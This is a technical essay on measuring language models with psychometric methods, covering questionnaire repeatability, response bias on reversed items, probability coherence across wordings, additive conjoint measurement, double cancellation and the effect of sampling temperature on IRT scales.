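Getting nearly the same scores each time a questionnaire is repeated doesn't show that the scores measure the intended trait. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models seven psychological questionnaires on topics such as personality, moral values and social dominance, five times each in Chinese and in English. Repeated runs of one model were much closer to each other than to the runs of other models, and the researchers could identify a model from its pattern of answers.

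Changing the language had a larger effect than running the questionnaire again. The models tended to score higher on purity, loyalty and authority in Chinese, and higher on fairness and agreeableness in English. The language also affected whether they answered. After retries, the models gave no valid answer to 13.3% of items (17.2% in English and 9.5% in Chinese). Kimi-K2 gave none to 34.1% in English and 6.5% in Chinese. More runs in one language would estimate the profile for that language more precisely but wouldn't reduce the difference between the two profiles. An average over valid answers also leaves out the items a model declines to answer, which differ between models.

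GPT-5.4 repeated its answers more closely than Kimi-K2 did. This could reflect a difference in consistency, but it could also reflect a difference in strength of preference. Two sampled answers differ with probability 2P(1 − P), so a model that leans only slightly towards one option will change its answers more often than a model with a strong preference. Repeatability alone therefore can't establish that consistency is a separate trait.

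A profile can also repeat well because a response bias repeats well. A response bias is a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one option label, whatever the item asks. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated bias from trait by comparing items with opposite meanings. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" counts towards the trait and "I keep my cool" counts against it. Their model is

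response = midpoint ± (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

with a plus sign for the first kind of item and a minus sign for the second. On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent with a trait of 4 and no bias answers 4 and 2 on the two items. A respondent with a trait of 3 and a bias of 1 answers 4 and 4. If the questionnaire contains only items like "I worry about things", the two respondents are indistinguishable, however often they answer.

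Half the difference between a respondent's averages on the two kinds of item estimates how far the trait is from the midpoint. Half their sum, minus the midpoint, estimates the bias. Across a group of respondents, the two averages correlate negatively if respondents vary more in the trait than in bias, and positively if they vary more in bias. Under the model, bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation, where ρ is this correlation.

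Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models (46 open and 10 proprietary), with each item in a fresh session, and compared the results with answers from 20,993 people. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variation among people and 84% among models. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation among people and 81–90% among models.

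They then added 24 measures of risk preference, some of which involve choices between gambles. Among language models, an instrument's internal consistency fell almost linearly as its share of reversed items rose, with a correlation of −0.95. Instruments with few or no reversed items had reliability coefficients of 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items fell to about zero.

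Meyer and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero to eliminate sampling noise, so it can't explain these differences. A bias that recurs in every draw is part of the expected response, so classical test theory includes it in the true score. It is also part of the cell probability. The evaluator can detect it only by changing the items, for example by rotating the options to reveal a preference for the letter A.

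Even modest biases could produce the 81–90% share if training has made the models similar in their traits, because bias would then account for most of the remaining differences. The proprietary models had about as much bias as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as much on openness and extraversion.

Temperature zero may also exaggerate the size of a bias. On a 1-to-5 scale, a model that gives "4" a probability of 0.40 and each other answer 0.15 always answers 4 at temperature zero, but its expected answer is 3.25. Meyer and colleagues think it is implausible that sampling would substantially change their results, given the size of their effects. The relation between reversed items and internal consistency also held when they used the models' token scores instead of generated text.

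### Wording noise and persistent incoherence

Rewording a question can show whether an error is specific to one phrasing or recurs across several. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests this on seven recent models by checking whether each model's probability judgements are consistent with one another. In one item, a model reads reports about whether a textile plant will close, along with the track records of the newspapers that made them. In separate calls, it estimates the probability that the plant will close, that a particular newspaper is careful, that the plant will close if that newspaper is careful, and that the plant will close if that newspaper is careless. The correct values for the last three are 0.258, 0.114 and 0.374. They combine to 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, the correct answer to the first question.

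A model can be wrong about the plant and still be coherent if its direct answer matches the combination of its own other answers. Potash calls the difference between the direct answer and that combination, in log-odds, the residual. He asked a subset of items in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". Residuals of 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 across the three wordings of one item would suggest noise, while 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 would suggest that the model's judgements are incoherent under any wording.

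To estimate the two parts, Potash calculates the variance of each item's residuals across its three wordings. The average of these variances over the items is the noise variance. He then takes the mean square of the items' average residuals and subtracts a third of the noise variance, which remains after averaging over three wordings. The square root of the result is the persistent residual.

| Model | Noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) |
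|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) |

Gemini and GLM had the same average residual, 0.26, when Potash used only the first wording. By these estimates, a typical residual averaged over ten wordings would be about 0.20 for GLM and 0.32 for Gemini, and Gemini's would not fall below 0.28 however many wordings were added. The intervals overlap, so the difference between the two models is uncertain. The estimates are based on only 83 residuals per model with all three wordings.

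Most of the persistent incoherence varied from item to item, and little of it shifted answers in a common direction, so applying the same correction to every answer would not remove it. In this respect it resembles the interactions in an IRT model.

Potash's noise mixes the effect of wording with random variation between draws, because he asked each wording only once. When a residual changes from one wording to another, either could be the cause. Several draws for each wording would separate the two. If the residual varies as much between draws of the same wording as between different wordings, the wording has no detectable effect and the evaluator may as well repeat one prompt. If it varies much more between wordings, extra calls should go to new wordings. His three wordings are also close paraphrases, so a residual that persisted across all of them might still change if the question were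 asked in a very different form.

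## Response probabilities, temperature and the claim to an interval scale

An analyst who reports traits of 0, 1 and 3 for three language models usually means more than their order. On an interval scale, the gap between the second and third models is twice the gap between the first and second. That ratio stays the same if the analyst changes the zero or the unit, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. On an ordinal scale only the order has meaning, so the analyst could just as well report e^θ in place of each trait θ. The traits would then be 1, 2.7 and 20.1, and the second gap would be about ten times the first.

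Claims about trends depend on the type of scale. Truong and colleagues found that their checkpoints' traits, θ, rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If they had reported e^θ instead, the same checkpoints would have shown accelerating progress.

Equal steps on an instrument's scale may not be equal steps in what it measures. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, an earlier edition of the Stanford AIMS Lab textbook, compare a benchmark score to the height of the mercury in a thermometer. People trust the height as a measure of temperature because they know how mercury expands. *Measurement and Mind* (2024), a critique of measurement in psychology, describes how difficult it was to gain that knowledge. The Dutch scientist Herman Boerhaave owned mercury and alcohol thermometers with the same marks for freezing and boiling water, but they disagreed between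 those points because the two liquids expand differently. An IRT model's assumed response curve plays the same role as the assumed expansion of the liquid.

### How order alone could give an interval scale

Length has a well-founded scale because people can lay rods end to end and count them, but abilities can't be combined this way. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey published additive conjoint measurement, a theory that avoids this problem by scaling two factors together. For language models, the factors are the models and the items, and the data are comparisons between model-item pairs, such as whether model A is more likely to answer item 1 correctly than model B is to answer item 2 correctly.

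An additive scale gives each respondent a number f and each item a number g, so that one cell has a higher probability than another exactly when its f + g is larger. In IRT terms, f is the trait θ and g is −b. The theory lists conditions on the order of the cells under which such numbers exist and are unique except for the choice of their zero points and shared unit. Both f and g are then interval scales.

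Single cancellation is the simpler condition. If one respondent has a higher probability than another on some item, it must not have a lower probability on any other item. Likewise, the items must have the same order of difficulty for every respondent.

Double cancellation concerns the spacing. Write p(i, j) for the probability of respondent i on item j. For any three respondents and three items:

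if p(1, 2) ≥ p(2, 1) and p(2, 3) ≥ p(3, 2), then p(1, 3) ≥ p(3, 1)

On an additive scale, the two premises are f₁ + g₂ ≥ f₂ + g₁ and f₂ + g₃ ≥ f₃ + g₂. Adding them and cancelling f₂ and g₂ gives f₁ + g₃ ≥ f₃ + g₁, which is the conclusion. If the premises hold in the data but the conclusion does not, no values of f and g can reproduce the order of the cells.

### A grid that no additive scale fits

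These are invented cell probabilities for three models and three items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Model 2 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Model 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Every row falls from left to right and every column falls from top to bottom, so single cancellation holds. Both premises of double cancellation also hold, since 0.70 ≥ 0.65 and 0.35 ≥ 0.30. The conclusion requires 0.40 ≥ 0.50, which is false, so double cancellation fails. These models have a clear ranking, but no interval scale describes them on these items.

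Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, shows that only comparisons between a stronger respondent on a harder item and a weaker respondent on an easier item can reveal such a failure. The order of the rows and columns already settles 27 of the grid's 36 pairs of cells. Only the other nine contain information about spacing, and double cancellation uses three of them.

In practice, cell probabilities are estimated with sampling error. With T independent draws per cell, the gap between 0.40 and 0.50 has a standard error of √((0.24 + 0.25)/T). At T = 50 this is 0.099, so the decisive gap of 0.10 is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. At T = 1,000 the standard error is 0.022, and the gap is about 4.5 standard errors.

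The premises are less certain than the conclusion because their gaps are only 0.05, or 2.4 standard errors at T = 1,000. If either premise is false, there is no violation, so the evidence against an additive scale is only as strong as the weakest of the three comparisons. Raising the premises' gaps to 4.5 standard errors as well would take about 3,500 draws per cell.

Passing the test on a grid this small would be weak evidence of additive structure. Nine cells without ties can be ordered in 42 ways that keep the rows and columns consistent, and only six of these violate double cancellation. If all 42 were equally likely, a grid with no real additive structure would still pass 86% of the time.

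Passing the test would also not determine the spacing precisely. If the 0.40 were 0.52, the grid would satisfy double cancellation, and traits of 8, 5 and 0 with difficulties of 0, 2 and 6 would reproduce the order of the cells, as would many other values. The order shows that the gap between models 2 and 3 is larger than the gap between models 1 and 2, but the first gap could be 1.1 times the second or 100 times. More items with difficulties in between would narrow the range. The theory gives a single ratio only under the assumption that respondents and items are graded finely enough to fill every gap, which no finite benchmark satisfies.

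Double cancellation on every 3 × 3 part of a table is necessary for an additive scale, but it may not be sufficient, because larger tables must meet further conditions. Michell describes an infinite hierarchy of cancellation conditions, and we can test only a finite part of it on any finite table.

### Testing for an additive scale with repeated draws

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, explain that in an IRT model the additive relations hold between expected values, which nobody can observe in human testing. In their view, item response theorists have to hypothesise that a quantitative trait exists and then test the whole model against the data.

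Stanford AIMS Lab argues that language models remove the obstacle because repeated draws estimate each cell probability directly. An analyst can then test whether the probabilities are additive, which earlier analysts had to assume.

Comparing cells three pairs at a time is impractical for a whole benchmark, and sampling error would produce some violations in any large table. The textbook's alternative is to fit one free curve to all the cells:

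p = F(θ − b)

F can have any shape as long as it never falls. The analyst starts with trial values of θ and b and plots each cell's observed share against θ − b. Isotonic regression then finds the non-decreasing step function closest to the shares, averaging neighbouring shares wherever they fall from left to right. The analyst adjusts θ and b to improve the fit and repeats these steps until the fit stops improving.

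On the 3 × 3 grid, one best fit replaces 0.70 and 0.65 with 0.675 and matches the other seven cells exactly. At T = 1,000, the two differences of 0.025 are each about 1.7 standard errors. Their root sum of squares is 2.4, the same value as in the weakest comparison.

When the Rasch model fits badly, either the logistic shape is wrong or the cells are not additive. Fitting the free curve shows which. Suppose every item has four options and a language model that knows nothing still gets 25% right. The probability of a correct answer never drops below 0.25, so the logistic curve fits badly. But if the guessing rate is the same for every item, the probability still rises with θ − b, and the free curve fits. The interval scale still holds, and only the assumed shape was wrong. If even the best free curve misses by more than sampling error, the table contains interactions that no common curve can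 account for.

The free curve can always match the data at least as well as the logistic curve, so a better fit alone does not show that the logistic curve is wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends comparing the free curve with the 2PL to see whether the items need separate slopes.

### Why the 2PL does not meet the conditions

In the 2PL, the same difference in θ produces a larger difference in log-odds on an item with a higher discrimination, so the items have no common unit. For example, three models with θ = 1, 0 and −1 might answer three items. The first item has a = 0.5 and b = −3.6, the second has a = 2 and b = 0, and the third has a = 0.5 and b = 3.6.

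| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| θ = 0 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| θ = −1 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The rows and columns have consistent orders, and both premises hold (0.88 ≥ 0.86 and 0.14 ≥ 0.12), but the conclusion, 0.21 ≥ 0.79, is false. An exact 2PL table can therefore violate double cancellation by a wide margin.

Stanford AIMS Lab concludes that single cancellation holds in the 2PL, because the models keep the same order on every item as long as all discriminations are positive. But single cancellation also requires the items to keep the same order for every model, and that order can change because curves with different slopes cross. For a model with θ = 1.5, item 2 would be easier than item 1, with probabilities of a correct answer of 0.95 and 0.93.

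The 2PL still assigns numbers to the traits, but its unit comes from the logistic formula and a convention such as setting the standard deviation of θ to 1. According to the textbook, such a scale is good enough for ranking and selecting models, and discarding items until the discriminations match would waste information. On the safety benchmarks of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the fitted discriminations differed so much that an additive scale seems unlikely. But their tests assumed a logistic curve, and a curve of free shape might account for part of the difference.

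### What can go wrong with the test

If the table passes, the result supports an additive scale but not the Rasch model in particular, since F may have another shape. The result applies only to the models and items tested. If the table fails, the analyst loses the interval scale but keeps a consistent ranking as long as the models have the same order on every item. Stanford AIMS Lab distinguishes faulty items, which the analyst can remove, from real differences in skill, such as when a model is strong in mathematics and weak in coding. If the differences are real, one trait cannot describe the whole benchmark.

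Removing items is also an easy way to cheat. Dropping any one of the three items from the grid above leaves a table that fits an additive scale, because testing double cancellation takes at least three items. An analyst who deletes items until a table passes has shown very little unless each deletion had a reason independent of the result, or the remaining items also pass when tested on new models.

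With enough draws, nearly every large table will probably fail the test, because any interaction moves a cell off the common curve and more draws make even small departures detectable. In the earlier rough estimate from Wang and colleagues' nine-model panel, a typical departure from the Rasch curve was about 1 in log-odds. An analyst would therefore learn more from the size of the departures from the best free curve than from a pass or fail. If these are small compared with the trait differences of interest, treating the scale as an interval scale may do little harm.

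Passing the test perfectly would still not establish what trait the scale measures. The textbook gives the example of a coding benchmark assembled from public code, where the models' memorisation of that code could form a perfectly additive scale.

It is unclear whether anyone has run the test on repeated draws from language models. The textbook's example uses one answer from each of 50 Open LLM Leaderboard models to each of 100 items. Sorting the table's rows and columns by their totals gathers the correct answers towards one corner, which the textbook presents as a visible sign of additive structure. A table generated by the 2PL would look much the same after sorting, so this pattern can't establish an interval scale.

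Researchers have collected data closer to what the test needs. Wang and colleagues took 40 draws per cell, so a gap of 0.10 near p = 0.5 is about 0.9 standard errors. Truong and colleagues took up to 2,500, and with 2,500 draws the same gap would be about seven standard errors. Both teams used their draws to fit Rasch curves.

The closest precedent is a 2011 study of human reading tests. *Measurement and Mind* describes how Andrew Kyngdon converted data that fit the Rasch model to response proportions and tested the cancellation conditions on them. The data supported the conditions only under specific circumstances, and Kyngdon concluded that an IRT model's fit may indicate only an ordinal structure. Response proportions for people have to pool different readers, so testing the conditions on repeated draws from single language models would be more direct.

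### Temperature changes the unit

Suppose an item has two possible answers, each a single token, and the model can give nothing else. If the positive answer has score s₁ and the other has s₂, its log-odds at temperature τ are

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (s₁ − s₂)/τ

At τ = 1, a probability of 0.70 has log-odds of 0.85. At τ = 0.5, the log-odds double to 1.69 and the probability rises to 0.84.

If the Rasch model holds at τ = 1, the log-odds at τ = 0.5 are 2(θ − b). A new Rasch fit would therefore double every difference between traits and every difference between difficulties, although the models and items are the same. An analyst who instead sets the standard deviation of the traits to 1 and estimates a common discrimination would report unchanged traits and a doubled discrimination. *Measurement and Mind* makes the general point that setting the Rasch slope to 1 is a choice, and any other positive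 value would work. Two analysts with the same data can therefore disagree about whether temperature has changed the traits only because they chose different conventions.

Dividing all the log-odds by the same temperature τ preserves the order of the cells, so on items of this kind, a table that violates double cancellation at τ = 1 also violates it at every other temperature above zero. The ratios between trait differences also stay the same, so changing the temperature changes only the unit of an additive scale.

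Temperature does affect how easily sampling can detect a violation. If the 3 × 3 grid came from two-option items at τ = 1, halving the temperature would widen the gaps in the premises from 0.05 to 0.07. At 1,000 draws per cell, the weakest comparison would rise from 2.4 to 4.0 standard errors. At much lower temperatures, nearly all the shares would be 0 or 1, and sampling would again fail to reveal the order.

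All the respondents in a table should have the same temperature. These are the probabilities for one set of weights run at two temperatures:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| τ = 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The lower-temperature version does better on the first two items and worse on the third, which violates single cancellation. An analyst could mistake this pattern for a difference in skill.

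Setting τ = 1 for every model doesn't make the models comparable, because training determines the size of their token scores. A model whose scores are all twice as large as another's behaves at τ = 2 exactly as the other does at τ = 1. The respondents' slopes may therefore differ even at the same temperature, and a single free curve would then fit badly.

### Where the exact rule fails

With more than two options, lowering the temperature to τ still divides the log-odds between any two options by τ, but the log-odds of the right answer against all the others are not generally divided by τ. Suppose two cells both have p = 0.40 at τ = 1. The first has one wrong answer, with probability 0.60, and the second has two, with probability 0.30 each. At τ = 0.5, the first cell's p falls to 0.31 and the second's rises to 0.47. As τ approaches zero, the first goes to 0 and the second to 1.

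When items have several options, changing the temperature can change the order of the cells, so a table might meet the cancellation conditions at one temperature and violate them at another. A change in temperature can also alter more than the trait's unit, because respondents differ in how they spread probability over the wrong answers.

The exact rule also fails for refusals in free text, for models that reason before they answer and for samplers that drop unlikely tokens. In these cases, an evaluator has to measure the effect of temperature by sampling answers at each temperature.

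### Near zero temperature, only the order remains

Take three models with θ = 2.5, 0.7 and −1, and three two-option items with b = −2, 0 and 2. As τ approaches zero, each cell probability goes to 1 if θ is above b and to 0 if it is below. The first model gives a positive answer to all three items, the second to the first two, and the third only to the first. The table would be the same for any value of the second model's θ between 0 and 2, so it shows the order of the models but not the distances between them.

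Psychologists call this pattern a Guttman scale, after Louis Guttman. A respondent that passes a hard item also passes every easier one.

The information formula shows how the distances disappear. Measured on the τ = 1 scale, one draw gives information p(1 − p)/τ² about θ, with p taken at temperature τ:

| θ − b | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
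| 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.0000002 |

Responses from a model sampled at low temperature show very precisely whether its trait is above or below an item's difficulty, as long as the two are close. Its responses to all other items are predictable in advance. An evaluator who already knew the difficulties from a fit at τ = 1 could still place the model between two neighbouring items. But if all the data come from models sampled at low temperature, they determine only the order of the difficulties as well.

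Researchers nevertheless fit IRT models to answers at temperature zero and get finite trait estimates, because real tables contain exceptions to the Guttman pattern. Since sampling adds no randomness at temperature zero, these exceptions come largely from interactions, which the IRT model treats as chance. If the interactions are normally distributed with a typical size of 1 on the τ = 1 scale, the fitted trait differences will be about 1.7 times as large as on that scale. If the typical size is 0.5, they will be about 3.4 times as large. The unit of a scale fitted at temperature zero therefore depends on how irregular the models are across items.

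### The Rasch paradox

Better conditions improve measurement in other sciences, but Michell argues that if psychologists could remove every outside influence on people's answers, a Rasch scale would become a Guttman scale and the distances would vanish. He compares the distances to planets that an astronomer sees around a star through a haze. If the planets disappear when the haze clears, they were probably an effect of the haze. Later writers call this problem the Rasch paradox.

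Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, describes a Rasch answer as positive when the trait plus a random error exceeds the item's difficulty. Without the error, an answer would show only whether the trait exceeds the difficulty, so all the information about the distance between them comes from the assumed distribution of the error.

This assumption can change the estimated spacing of the items. Suppose a model has probabilities of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88 on three items. With logistic errors, the two gaps in difficulty are equal. With normal errors, the second gap is 0.91 times the first. With errors from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values much more often, it is 1.87 times the first. We can't tell which distribution is correct from one row of the table, but several rows can narrow the choice because the same spacing has to work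 for every model. The free-curve test checks whether such a spacing exists.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh defend IRT by arguing that real answers contain error, so a Guttman scale is too strict to describe them. They treat the Rasch model as a probabilistic version of additive conjoint measurement. When researchers test its fit, they test the assumption of a quantitative trait together with the model's other assumptions, as is normal in science. Michell replies that the usual fit tests are weak, because data from a merely ordinal attribute can fit the model and test-makers remove the items that don't. He accepts cancellation tests as more relevant but still second best, because they extract evidence from the structure of the errors. He wants a theory that explains what makes one item demand, say, twice as much of an ability as another.

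Researchers also disagree about what the Rasch model represents. *Measurement and Mind* reports Kyngdon's 2008 argument that the model maps probabilities to numbers, whereas representational measurement must map empirical objects or events. Borsboom and Zand Scholten reply in *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) that fitting the model doesn't automatically achieve conjoint measurement but could in principle. Whether it does depends on what one accepts as empirical, which they regard as an open philosophical question. With language models, repeated sampling strengthens their case, because a count of 700 refusals in 1,000 draws is a record of events. The probability must still be inferred from the count, but the inference is much more direct than it is with people.

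Sijtsma and Emons (2013), in *Separating models, ideas, and data to avoid a paradox*, deny that the Rasch paradox exists. They argue that the debate confuses formal models, ideas about how people answer, and the data people produce. They were replying to Stephen Humphry, who held that the paradox can occur if the measurement procedure is precise enough. Michell (2014), in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, maintains that the paradox is genuine.

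Language models make the disagreement more concrete, because an evaluator can reduce randomness in two ways. Taking more draws at τ = 1 reduces the sampling error in the estimate of p without changing p. The estimated distances become more precise, so no paradox arises. Lowering the temperature changes p itself, and the answers lose the information about distances.

Whether lowering the temperature improves the measurement depends on what counts as error. If the randomness of single answers is a disturbance that hides the trait, a colder model gives cleaner data and the paradox applies. If the trait is the model's tendency to answer in a certain way at τ = 1, the colder model is a different respondent, and losing the distances is not surprising.

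Michell's haze comparison also fits two-option items badly. The difference between the two token scores exists before the sampler makes any random choice, and an evaluator with access to the scores can still read it at temperature zero. So the cells contain a quantity that doesn't come from sampling error. The cancellation conditions test the separate question of whether these quantities can be split additively into one trait per model and one difficulty per item.

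### Before comparing two scales

Suppose one developer reports, from a Rasch fit at τ = 1, that safety training raised a model's refusal trait by 0.5, and another reports a rise of 0.8 at τ = 0.5. If the items had two single-token answers and the two scales were otherwise the same, the second rise would equal 0.4 at τ = 1, which is smaller than the first. No such conversion exists for free-text refusals, so the two figures are not comparable until someone tests both models under the same settings.

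Each report has to state the temperature and any other sampling settings, the prompt format, the number of answer options and the rule for scoring a reply as positive. It also has to state how the analyst set the zero and the unit, because fixing the discrimination at 1 and fixing the standard deviation of the traits at 1 give different numbers. The second convention makes the unit depend on which models are in the analysis, so adding several very weak models would shrink the reported gap between two strong ones. An analyst who claims an interval scale should also report the number of draws per cell, the misses under the best free curve and any items removed.

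Items that appear on both scales can be used to check the scales directly. Suppose three shared items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 2 on one scale and −2, 0 and 4 on the other. Doubling the first set gives the second, so the scales agree apart from their unit. If the second set were −2, 0 and 2.5, the gap between the two hardest items would be twice the gap between the two easiest on the first scale, but 1.25 times on the second. If sampling error cannot explain the mismatch, no change of zero and unit will convert one scale into the other, and a difference in θ on the first has no fixed equivalent on the second.
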